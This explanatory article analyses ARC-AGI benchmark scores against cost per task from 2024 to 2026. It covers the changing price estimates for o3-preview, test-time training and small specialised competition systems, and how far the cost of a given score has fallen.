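# ARC-AGI score versus cost per task, 2024–2026

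## What does the ARC-AGI cost chart measure, and what did o3 cost on it?

ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a family of puzzle benchmarks for AI systems. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. He wanted puzzles that ordinary people find easy but that a machine cannot solve by recalling its training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop in 2024, now maintains the benchmarks and tests commercial models on them.

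The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) publishes two numbers for each system: the share of puzzles solved and the dollars spent per puzzle. The cost matters because a developer can often raise the score by letting a model work longer or try again, which takes more computation when the model answers (test-time compute) and so costs more. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* says bluntly that "naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science."

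### The puzzles and the test sets

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a very small example task. The solver sees three pairs of two-by-two grids. In each pair, the first grid has one coloured cell and three black ones, and the second has that colour in all four cells. The solver then gets a new grid with a single coloured cell in the bottom right corner and has to produce the second grid without being told the rule. Real tasks are harder, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. As in the example, an answer counts only if every cell is right. People and machines both get two attempts.

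ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, consists of grid puzzles that often depend on a single rule. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but uses several interacting rules, or a rule that depends on context. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static grids with interactive games that have no stated rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a scoring method that compares the number of actions a player needs with the number people need.

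Each version has several sets of tasks, and a score means little unless the set is named. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* lists 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks, 100 semi-private tasks and 100 private ones. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training tasks and 120 in each of the other three sets. Anyone can download the public tasks, so a model may well have been trained on them. ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private tasks, but to test models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, it has to send the tasks to their servers. It requires those companies not to retain the data, and acknowledges that some leakage is possible. Almost nobody receives the private tasks, which determine the results of the foundation's annual competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests.

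The ARC-AGI-1 sets also differ in difficulty. When the foundation introduced the semi-private set in 2024, it ran older programs on it as a check. The program that won the 2020 competition solved 39% of the public evaluation tasks but only 17% of the semi-private ones, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. The cost chart uses semi-private scores for commercial models. Each score comes from a single run on 100 tasks, with each task worth about a percentage point, so small gaps between systems deserve little weight.

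### How the chart works

The chart plots score on the vertical axis and cost per task on the horizontal axis, so a good system sits at the top left, with a high score and a low cost. Lines connect one model's results at different reasoning effort settings (low, medium, high and so on), which control how long the model reasons before it answers.

The cost axis is logarithmic. On the March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize* entry, it runs from a tenth of a cent to $100, and each step multiplies the cost by ten. A fall from $20 to $2 takes up as much room as a fall from 20 cents to 2 cents. A logarithmic scale is the only practical way to fit such different systems on one page, but it makes very large differences in spending look small.

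The calculation behind each point is simple. Companies charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word, with one price for the tokens a customer sends in and a higher one for the tokens that the model writes. ARC Prize multiplies the tokens by the price and divides by the number of tasks:

cost per task = (tokens used × price per token) ÷ number of tasks

The chart uses public list prices. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize does not estimate what a run costs the model's provider in hardware and electricity. This is sensible because outsiders can check list prices but not profit margins. It also means that a point on the chart can move when a company changes its prices, even if the model stays the same.

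Some systems on the chart cost more than others that score higher. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3-pro at high effort scored 59.3% on ARC-AGI-1 for $4.16 per task, while the ordinary o3 at high effort scored 60.8% for $0.50. The cost-score frontier, a type of Pareto frontier, is made up of the systems that no other system beats on both cost and score, so it excludes o3-pro. The smaller o4-mini scored lower than both, at 58.7%, but neither excludes it from the frontier because it cost less, at about $0.41 per task.

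A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also limits the chart to systems that "required less than $10,000 to run". The foundation set this limit in 2024, when it opened a leaderboard without limits on computing power but wanted to discourage brute force. For 100 semi-private tasks, the limit equals $100 per task. The foundation does not always apply it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports semi-private runs that cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

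The foundation has often put the human cost at about $5 per task, roughly what it would take to pay someone to solve one. In its ARC-AGI-2 trials, it paid participants $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task solved, which came to $17 per task (ARC Prize, 2025). It reported that figure but put the true limit at $2 to $5, because it judged that most of the money had gone towards getting people to attend. Both figures are based on wages, so they depend on how participants are paid as much as on how difficult the puzzles are.

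### The o3-preview test

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, meaning a language model that writes many intermediate steps before it answers. ARC Prize had already tested an early version, now known as o3-preview. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores far above any earlier ones. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model earlier that year, had scored 5%.

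At OpenAI's direction, the foundation ran the model at two levels of compute, which differed in the number of samples, or complete attempts, per task. With 6 samples per task, o3-preview used 33.5 million tokens on the 100 semi-private tasks and scored 75.7%. With 1,024 samples, it used 5.7 billion tokens and scored 87.5%. ARC Prize labels the smaller run "high efficiency" and the larger one "low efficiency", but these are easy to mix up, and "low compute" and "high compute" are clearer. OpenAI has not explained how the system turned many attempts into one answer, though voting among them is a common method.

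The extra money paid for more attempts rather than longer reasoning on each one. The low-compute run made 600 attempts in all and the high-compute run made 102,400, some 170 times as many, with both using about 56,000 tokens per attempt. The high-compute run scored 11.8 points higher. Toby Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford, calculated that it wrote about 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

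The high-compute run still missed about 9% of tasks on the public evaluation set. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) described one whose answer he saw at once. The solver has to draw a line between single blue squares and turn blue any rectangle that the line crosses.

### Three prices for the same run

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so it never had a list price, and ARC Prize had to use another model's price to calculate its cost. ARC Prize has done this three times, while the score, samples and tokens stayed the same. The table applies each price to the published token counts.

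| Semi-private set, 100 tasks | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens in total | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per task at $60 per million tokens (December 2024) | $20.10 | $3,420 |
| Cost per task at $600 per million tokens (March 2025) | $201 | $34,200 |
| Cost per task at $80 per million tokens (December 2025) | $26.80 | $4,560 |

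The first estimate used $60 per million tokens, then OpenAI's price for output from o1, the model before o3. ARC Prize published a cost only for the low-compute run. It noted that pricing for the high-compute run was still undecided and that this run had used roughly 172 times as much computation. Willison multiplied the $6,677 reported for the low-compute run on the 400 public tasks by 172 and got more than $1.1 million. The same calculation for the semi-private set gives about $3,400 per task.

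In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a costlier version of o1 for which OpenAI charged $600 per million output tokens. This raised every estimate tenfold, to about $200 per task for the smaller run and $34,400 for the larger (172 times $200, slightly more than the token count gives). Knoop told TechCrunch that o1-pro was the closer comparison because of the amount of test-time compute, but was "still a proxy". TechCrunch and Ord both rounded the figure for the larger run to $30,000. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives $20,000, which matches none of the three prices.

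The third estimate, dated 10 December 2025, uses OpenAI's o3-pro price of $80 per million output tokens. For the semi-private set, 33.5 million tokens at that price cost $2,680, or $26.80 per task, and 5.7 billion cost $456,000, or $4,560 per task. These per-task costs match ARC Prize's figures, except that it lists $26.80 as $26.

In the foundation's table, the row for the low-compute run on the public set is inconsistent with the others. It still lists $66,772 for 111 million tokens, or $167 per task, which works out at about $600 per million tokens. The total is ten times the original $6,677, so it seems to be left over from the o1-pro estimate. At $80 per million tokens, the run would cost $8,880, or about $22 per task. As listed, the public rows imply that the high-compute run cost 11 times as much as the low-compute one, although it used 86 times as many tokens. The 86-fold increase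 is also odd, because the number of samples rose 171-fold, as it did on the semi-private set. ARC Prize gives no reason for the difference. The semi-private rows are safer to quote.

The latest estimate is at least based on the price of a model from the o3 generation, but it may be too high. In March 2025 ARC Prize promised to update its figures once o3 itself had an official price. OpenAI set one in April, at $40 per million output tokens, but the foundation eventually used o3-pro's price instead. At $40, the low-compute run would have cost about $13 per task. OpenAI also sells the "pro" models as versions that put more computation into each answer. If their higher price per token covers extra attempts that the customer never sees, then applying it to o3-preview, whose token count already includes every sample, counts those attempts twice. OpenAI has not published enough about these models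 to show whether this is the case.

The choice of price has changed what people concluded from the test. When the cost estimate rose tenfold, Ord noted that o3-preview was now barely above the trend of the o1 models, and became less impressed by the improvement. The 2025 year-end price moves the point most of the way back to its original position, which makes that argument much weaker. But Ord had also warned that later prices are an unreliable guide to what a model cost at the time of the test, because companies learn to run their models more cheaply, so $26 may be too low for December 2024. Token counts are the safest figures to report, since any dollar figure adds an assumption about what OpenAI would have charged. The low-compute run used 335,000 tokens per task, and the high-compute run used 57 million.

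### The o3 that OpenAI sold

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, along with the smaller o4-mini, and confirmed that it was a different model from o3-preview, the December model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences. The released o3 accepted images, while o3-preview had taken only text. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and did not offer customers as much test-time compute as o3-preview had used.

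The training data differed too. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, about 300 puzzles, which the rules allow. It did not train the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI, although that model's training data probably included some of the public puzzles from the web. When ARC Prize published the December results, it had not tested a version of o3-preview without the ARC-AGI training, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how many of the 75.7 points depended on it.

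The retest produced much lower scores. The costs here are for ARC-AGI-2.

| | o3, low | o3, medium | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 41% | 53% | 21% | 42% |
| ARC-AGI-2 score | 1.9% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task | $1.22 | $2.52 | $0.05 | $0.23 |

The ARC-AGI-2 scores are almost useless for comparing the models, because Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% on that benchmark as noise. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 at medium effort was the strongest publicly available model that ARC Prize had tested, even with seven of its 100 answers missing and marked wrong. Ord put its lead over o1 at 22 points, about half of o3-preview's 45-point lead, at a far lower cost.

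ARC Prize also tested both models at high effort but left the results off the leaderboard. Most of the requests timed out or returned nothing. o3 answered 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, 82% of them correctly, and o4-mini answered 29, 89% of them correctly. Those percentages are inflated because the tasks that came back first were mostly the easy ones. Counting the missing answers as wrong, as ARC Prize did for o3 at medium effort, would give o3 about 30%, which is surely too low. ARC Prize was therefore right to leave the runs out. It later got complete runs, one of which produced the 60.8% for o3 at high effort.

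### The price cut of June 2025

On 10 June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. OpenAI credited improvements in the software that runs o3, and Willison (2025) called it "the very same model". Some customers might reasonably have suspected that OpenAI had substituted a smaller model, but ARC Prize retested the April version of o3 and, according to Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT o3 API 80% price drop has no impact on performance*, found no difference from the original results.

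The price cut explains why the published costs show o3 at high effort as cheaper than o3 at medium effort, even though high effort uses more tokens. In April, before the cut, medium effort cost $2.52 per ARC-AGI-2 task. By the middle of the year, ARC Prize was listing high effort at $0.83. At the new price, the April run would have cost about $0.50 per task, less than high effort.

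## How do small specialised systems score well for cents per task?

The winning entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition was a small model built only for ARC puzzles. It cost about 20 cents per task to run, compared with roughly $20 in the first estimate for o3-preview's cheaper run, though it was tested on harder puzzles and solved far fewer. The competition's rules explain much of its design.

### What the competition allows

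Kaggle runs every entry on its own servers with no internet connection. Chollet and colleagues write that each 2025 entry had four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors (GPUs) and 12 hours to solve 240 unseen ARC-AGI-2 tasks, 120 semi-private and 120 private. That averages 12 minutes on one GPU per task.

Entries run without internet access, so they cannot send puzzles to GPT or Claude. Each team has to supply a whole model small enough to run on four fairly modest GPUs. Small models are generally worse at the long written reasoning that o3 relies on, so competitors have looked for other ways to use their 12 minutes. The limits apply only to the run itself, so a team can spend months, and as much money as it has, preparing a model before submitting it.

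According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the 2020 winner searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. Like the other early winners, it did not use a language model. Programs of this kind dominated until test-time training overtook them in 2024.

### Test-time training, step by step

Developers normally fix a language model's weights before anyone uses it. In test-time training, the system changes the weights again for each new puzzle, using the puzzle's own examples as training data. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, tested the method piece by piece. They started from Llama 3, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tuned it on synthetic puzzles in the style of ARC. For each test task, their system then went through four steps:

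1. It built practice puzzles by leaving out one example at a time. If a task came with three example pairs, the system hid the output of the third and kept the other two as examples, then did the same for the first and the second. Changing the order of the examples gave more puzzles.
2. It rotated and flipped the grids and swapped their colours to make further copies. A rule such as "blocks fall to the bottom" may turn into "blocks fall to the left", but every pair in the copy still follows it. The system used at most 250 practice puzzles per task.
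3. It trained on the practice puzzles for a small number of steps. The training left the main model alone and changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. Each task had its own adapter.
4. It solved transformed copies of the real puzzle, reversed each transformation and held a vote. It kept the three most common answers from each type of transformation, then submitted the two most common overall as its two attempts.

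In symbols, a task with K example pairs (x₁, y₁) to (x_K, y_K) gives K basic practice puzzles. Puzzle j asks for y_j, given x_j and all the other pairs. Training looks for the adapter weights θ that minimise

Σ_j −log P(y_j | x_j, the other pairs; θ)

which means raising the probability that the model gives to the correct outputs. The full method also sums over the transformed copies and counts errors on the outputs of the remaining examples.

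The researchers measured what each part contributed by testing a version of Llama with one billion parameters (weights) on 80 public evaluation tasks. The fine-tuned model solved 5 tasks without test-time training and 29, or about 36%, with it. The paper prints these figures as 5% and 29%, but it also describes a loss of 11 tasks as 38%, which is correct only if 29 is the number of tasks.

Removing the rotations, flips and colour changes cut the number of tasks solved from 29 to 13. Training on single input-output pairs, without the leave-one-out format, cut it to 18, and sharing one adapter among all the tasks cut it to 22. The choice of practice puzzles mattered more than anything else Akyürek and colleagues varied. The versions with one billion and three billion parameters scored the same after test-time training. The team had also tuned its settings on these 80 tasks, so the results may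 be slightly inflated.

On all 400 public evaluation tasks, test-time training raised an eight-billion-parameter model from 18.3% to 47.1%. The same procedure reached 53.0% with a model that another team, BARC, had fine-tuned. Adding BARC's program synthesis, in which a model writes a short program to turn each input into its output, raised the score to 61.9% (62.8% in the paper's table), about level with the human average of 60.2%. The combined system scored 47.5% on the semi-private set.

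### The 2024 and 2025 competitions

Before ARC Prize 2024, the record on ARC-AGI-1's private set was 33%. The winning team, the ARChitects, used test-time training and scored 53.5%, but the same methods soon scored poorly on ARC-AGI-2.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) ranks NVARC first among the 2025 entries, with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, followed by the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. It reports that NVARC cost $0.20 per task. That comes to $48 for 240 tasks, or about a dollar per GPU-hour if the entry used its whole allowance.

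NVARC was a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. They built on the ARChitects' 2024 system, including its test-time training. Their model had four billion parameters, and they generated a large amount of synthetic data to train it before the contest. According to ARC Prize (2025), the final entry was an ensemble that included parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a much smaller network.

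Training on synthetic puzzles with many invented rules gives a model a better starting point, and a few minutes of test-time training on each task then adapt it to that task's rule. Akyürek and colleagues gained six points by replacing their own fine-tuned model with BARC's, without changing the test-time procedure, which shows that the starting point matters. Synthetic puzzles also suit the competition's rules, because a team can generate them before the 12 hours begin.

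### Smaller and cheaper systems

The Tiny Recursive Model has only seven million parameters, less than a five-hundredth of NVARC's. Its developer, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won the 2025 competition's top paper award. The model keeps a draft answer and a separate block of numbers that serves as working notes. It revises the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

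CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. Training searches for the shortest description that reproduces the puzzle's grids, on the theory that a short rule explaining the examples is probably the right one. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle took around 20 minutes on an RTX 4070, a gaming graphics card.

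In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the blogger mvakde describes an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model trains from scratch in an hour and a half on one RTX 5090. The 67 cents covers the training and the answers for the whole public evaluation set. The model scores 7% on ARC-AGI-2. It learns from the example pairs of all the puzzles at once, including the test puzzles, but never sees the test answers.

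The answers were hidden, and Akyürek and colleagues' system also trains on the test tasks' examples, so some critics' objection that this was training on the test is weak. A better objection is that the model learns from all the test puzzles together, while test-time training usually trains on one at a time. mvakde accepts that the difference matters. When the same model trained on each task separately, its score fell to 20%, the same as CompressARC's.

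The model gets nearly the same score as the Tiny Recursive Model without any recursion, which also raises doubts about what makes the Tiny Recursive Model work. Much of its score seems to come from two simpler features, a way of encoding positions that lines up each input grid with its output and a learned label for each task. Removing either one cut the score to 24%. An earlier post, mvakde's *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, says that "seven million parameters" describes only the Tiny Recursive Model's core network. mvakde estimates that the total is more than 300 million with its table of puzzle labels included.

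AlexNot, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026), has no neural network. It uses an evolutionary search to find programs that compress a puzzle's examples as far as possible, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers for basic concepts. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 tasks in the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set (13.33%), using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035 per task, less than 1/5,000 of NVARC's.

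### The 2026 results

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Four teams scored above 85% on the ARC-AGI-2 private set (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. The winning score on this benchmark in 2025 was 24.03%.

Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but does not describe Chen's method or give its cost. The winning systems can run offline, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* required every entry to stay within Kaggle's computing limits. If those limits were similar to those in 2025, Chen's system also cost cents per task. Teams must publish their code to receive a prize, so other researchers will be able to measure the cost.

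Much smaller models improved as well. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard.

### What the cost per task leaves out

The published costs of these systems do not cover the same things.

| System | Test set | Score | Published cost or running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% | $0.20 per task for the test run |
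| Tiny Recursive Model | ARC-AGI-1, public | 45% | At least 3 days of training on four H100 GPUs (mvakde's estimate) |
| CompressARC | ARC-AGI-1, public | 20% | 20 minutes per task on a gaming GPU, training included |
| mvakde's transformer | ARC-AGI-1, public | 44% | $0.67 for the whole set, training included |
| AlexNot | ARC-AGI-2, public | 13.33% | $0.000035 per task for the search |

NVARC's published cost of 20 cents per task excludes pretraining its four-billion-parameter model, producing the synthetic puzzles and training the model on them. These steps could easily cost more than the test run. If preparation cost $10,000, that would add about $42 for each of the 240 test tasks, some 200 times the published cost.

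The chart also leaves out the cost of pretraining for commercial models, and mvakde objects that a developer with enough money can pretrain a model on material that resembles the test puzzles. The model then looks efficient because most of the work was done before the test. That is a fair criticism, but the omission is easier to defend for a general-purpose model, whose developer spreads the training cost over millions of other uses, than for a model that only solves ARC puzzles.

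Cost per task can mislead even when the total is complete. mvakde's 67 cents comes to less than a fifth of a cent per task when divided among the 400 public evaluation tasks. But someone with a single puzzle to solve would still have to train the model and pay for most of that training, which is why mvakde now reports the total. CompressARC trains on each puzzle separately, so its cost per task is the cost of attempting one puzzle. Its 20 minutes per puzzle would cost about 15 cents even at the roughly 45 cents per hour that mvakde's figures imply for a faster card.

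These figures exclude failed attempts and people's time. Teams made 15,154 submissions to the 2025 competition, so the winning score is the best of thousands of tries. If each submission had used $48 of computing, the total would have been about $730,000. That is an upper limit for the submissions, since many surely stopped early, but it excludes experiments that teams ran on their own machines.

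### Public, semi-private and private scores

The table's scores also come from different task sets, and scores can differ more between sets than between systems. Akyürek and colleagues' ensemble scored 14 points lower on the semi-private tasks than on the public evaluation tasks. They suggested that the semi-private tasks differ more from the training data. Developers can also study the public tasks while they design a system, even if they never train on the answers. This is a particular concern for AlexNot, because people who could look at the tasks wrote its pattern-matchers.

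Commercial models may have trained on the public puzzles, and hidden test sets do not fully solve this problem. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize took this as a sign that ARC puzzles were well represented in the training data. It believes that such models can also overfit to hidden tasks that closely resemble the public ones.

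Semi-private and private scores also differ because teams get feedback during a competition only on the semi-private tasks. Kaggle's public leaderboard shows each entry's score on those tasks, so a team can adjust its entry in response. The name "public leaderboard" is confusing because the leaderboard doesn't use the public puzzles. NVIDIA even attributed NVARC's 24.03% to the public leaderboard, while Chollet and colleagues list it as the private score.

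The same confusion affects AlexNot's best result. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's system and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC's own score of 24.03% comes from a different set of puzzles, so the gap of seven and a half points doesn't measure AlexNot's contribution. Measuring that would require running NVARC alone on the same semi-private tasks as the combined system.

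## How far has the price of a given score fallen, and why?

Commercial models are easier to compare over time because ARC Prize runs them on the same semi-private tasks. In December 2024, o3-preview's high-compute run scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $4,560 per task. In July 2026, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 89.0% at 2 cents per task, so the price fell about 228,000-fold in 19 months. Measured from o3-preview's low-compute run, which scored 75.7%, the price fell about 1,300-fold. Both comparisons rely on an estimated price for a model that OpenAI never sold, and comparisons between models that were on sale show smaller falls.

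### Why ARC Prize put cost beside score

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after o3-preview showed how far extra computation could raise a score on ARC-AGI-1. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the benchmark, lists the weaknesses of ARC-AGI-1 that shaped its successor. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks took only one or two steps of reasoning, the transformations followed statistical patterns, and brute-force search could succeed given enough computing power. In many ARC-AGI-2 tasks, each step depends on the result of the one before, so it is hard to guess the outcome without working through every step.

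Cost should be shown alongside score because a developer can pay for a thousand attempts at each puzzle, even when the puzzles are harder. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* describes ARC-AGI-2 as a test of both adaptability and efficiency, and says that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources".

The idea of judging systems by their efficiency goes back to Chollet's 2019 paper, which defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. Cost per task is a loose measure of that efficiency. Chollet's definition concerns how much experience and prior knowledge a system needs, whereas cost per task also depends on what a company charges, as the 2025 price cut for o3 showed.

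### Results with a published cost

The table lists semi-private results for which both a score and a cost are available. The o3-preview costs use the December 2025 estimate.

| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3-preview, low compute (OpenAI) | 75.7% | $26.80 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3-preview, high compute (OpenAI) | 87.5% | $4,560 |
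| ARC-AGI-1 | Mid-2025 | o3, high effort (OpenAI) | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | 96% | $7.17 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 79.5% | $0.30 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 |
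| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 31% | $0.81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2, extra-high effort (OpenAI) | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort (Anthropic) | 62.2% | $1.68 |
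| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 36.5% | $0.64 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 |

The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro, Opus 4.6 and Deep Think come from Vahdati and colleagues, and those for DeepSeek from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

By the end of 2025, a model could already be cheaper than a person. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, compares GPT-5.2's $1.90 per task with the $5 per task that ARC Prize paid people. ARC Prize paid only for solved tasks, so the fairer figure for GPT-5.2 is $1.90 divided by 52.9%, or about $3.60 per solved task, which is still less than $5. Vahdati and colleagues, however, estimate that even the most efficient frontier models cost 20 to 40 times as much as "human cognitive effort", so they must value that effort at far less than ARC Prize paid. DeepSeek's cost is under 7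 cents per solved task.

Newer models score higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2 they scored 95.8%, 94.2% and 93.8%, respectively. The list doesn't include costs, which are now the only way to distinguish these three models on ARC-AGI-1.

### From $4,560 to 2 cents

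Dividing $4,560 by $0.02 gives a 228,000-fold fall in price. The $4,560 depends on which of o3-preview's two runs is used and on the price assumed for its tokens. The next table shows each possible o3-preview cost divided by DeepSeek's $0.02.

| Assumed price per million tokens | Fall from low compute (75.7%) | Fall from high compute (87.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| $40 (o3 at its April 2025 release) | 670-fold | 114,000-fold |
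| $60 (o1) | 1,005-fold | 171,000-fold |
| $80 (o3-pro) | 1,340-fold | 228,000-fold |
| $600 (o1-pro) | 10,050-fold | 1,710,000-fold |

Rounding also adds uncertainty, because a published cost of $0.02 could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5 cents. At the o3-pro price, this puts the fall from the high-compute run between about 182,000-fold and 304,000-fold, and the fall from the low-compute run between about 1,070-fold and 1,790-fold. Under the most extreme assumptions, the fall ranges from about 540-fold to 2.3 million-fold. Nearly all of that range comes from the choice of run and the assumed price.

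The high-compute run is the weaker starting point for measuring the fall in price, because ARC Prize tested nothing between 6 samples and 1,024. Perhaps 100 samples would have scored nearly as well for a tenth of the money. So although that one run would have cost $4,560, there may have been a much cheaper way to reach 87.5% in December 2024.

The 1,340-fold fall from the low-compute run, by contrast, understates how much cheaper a score of 75.7% became, because DeepSeek's model scored 13 points higher than that run. Even at low effort, DeepSeek's model scored 84.0%, presumably for less than it cost at max effort.

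For models that were on sale, the price doesn't have to be assumed. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per task in December 2025, and less than eight months later DeepSeek came within two points of that score for about 1/580 of the cost. But GPT-5.2 Pro set its record at a high price, and its 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 was barely ahead of the ordinary GPT-5.2.

A closer match is Opus 4.8 at low effort, which scored 62.2% on ARC-AGI-2 for $1.68 per task, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. DeepSeek scored 61.4%, a difference of about one task, at 1/42 of the cost. It also cost about 1/48 as much as the ordinary GPT-5.2 and scored 8.5 points higher. A customer who had always chosen good-value models would have seen the price fall roughly 40- to 50-fold in 2026, rather than several hundredfold.

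### Fewer samples, fewer tokens or cheaper tokens?

Cost per task is the number of samples, times the tokens in each sample, times the price per token. For o3-preview, the sample and token counts are public, but the price per token is an estimate. DeepSeek's token count can be worked out from its price, which *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (Willison, 2026) lists as $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. If almost all of the 2 cents per task paid for output, the model wrote about 74,000 tokens per task, or about 37,000 for each of the two attempts the benchmark allows.

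| | From low compute | From high compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 to 2 (3-fold) | 1,024 to 2 (512-fold) |
| Tokens per sample | 56,000 to 37,000 (1.5-fold) | 56,000 to 37,000 (1.5-fold) |
| Price per million tokens | $80 to $0.27 (296-fold) | $80 to $0.27 (296-fold) |
| All three multiplied | About 1,340-fold | About 228,000-fold |

The middle row is the least precise, since rounding alone means DeepSeek's figure could be anywhere from 28,000 to 46,000 tokens per attempt. Even so, shorter answers explain very little of the fall in cost. Cheaper tokens account for most of the fall from the low-compute run. For the high-compute run, the reduction in samples matters even more than cheaper tokens.

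Vahdati and colleagues had already reported a 390-fold fall in cost per task in one year, from o3-preview's high-compute run ($4,560) to GPT-5.2 Pro ($11.64). (They round the first cost to $4,500, but the unrounded figures give 392.) They say the fall "largely reflects reduced test-time parallelism", meaning that the older system made far more attempts in parallel.

Almost all of the 390-fold fall in price disappears when the comparison starts from the low-compute run, which used six samples instead of 1,024. GPT-5.2 Pro was only 2.3 times cheaper than that run.

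Even allowing for this objection, models improved considerably. GPT-5.2 Pro also scored almost 15 points more than the low-compute run, and a model that reaches that score without a thousand extra samples per task is a better model. However, GPT-5.2 Pro may have used more attempts than it appears, since OpenAI's "pro" models may combine several without showing them to the customer.

### Why the tokens got cheaper

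The 296-fold fall in token price is the product of three factors. The first, a factor of two from $80 to $40, is the gap between o3-pro and the o3 that OpenAI released, so it may only reflect how ARC Prize made its estimate. The second, a factor of five from $40 to $8, comes from the June 2025 price cut on an unchanged model. The third, a factor of about 30 from $8 to $0.27, comes from switching to another company's model.

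That model is cheap to run. Only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters are active for each token, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 30-fold difference comes from less computation and how much from lower profit margins.

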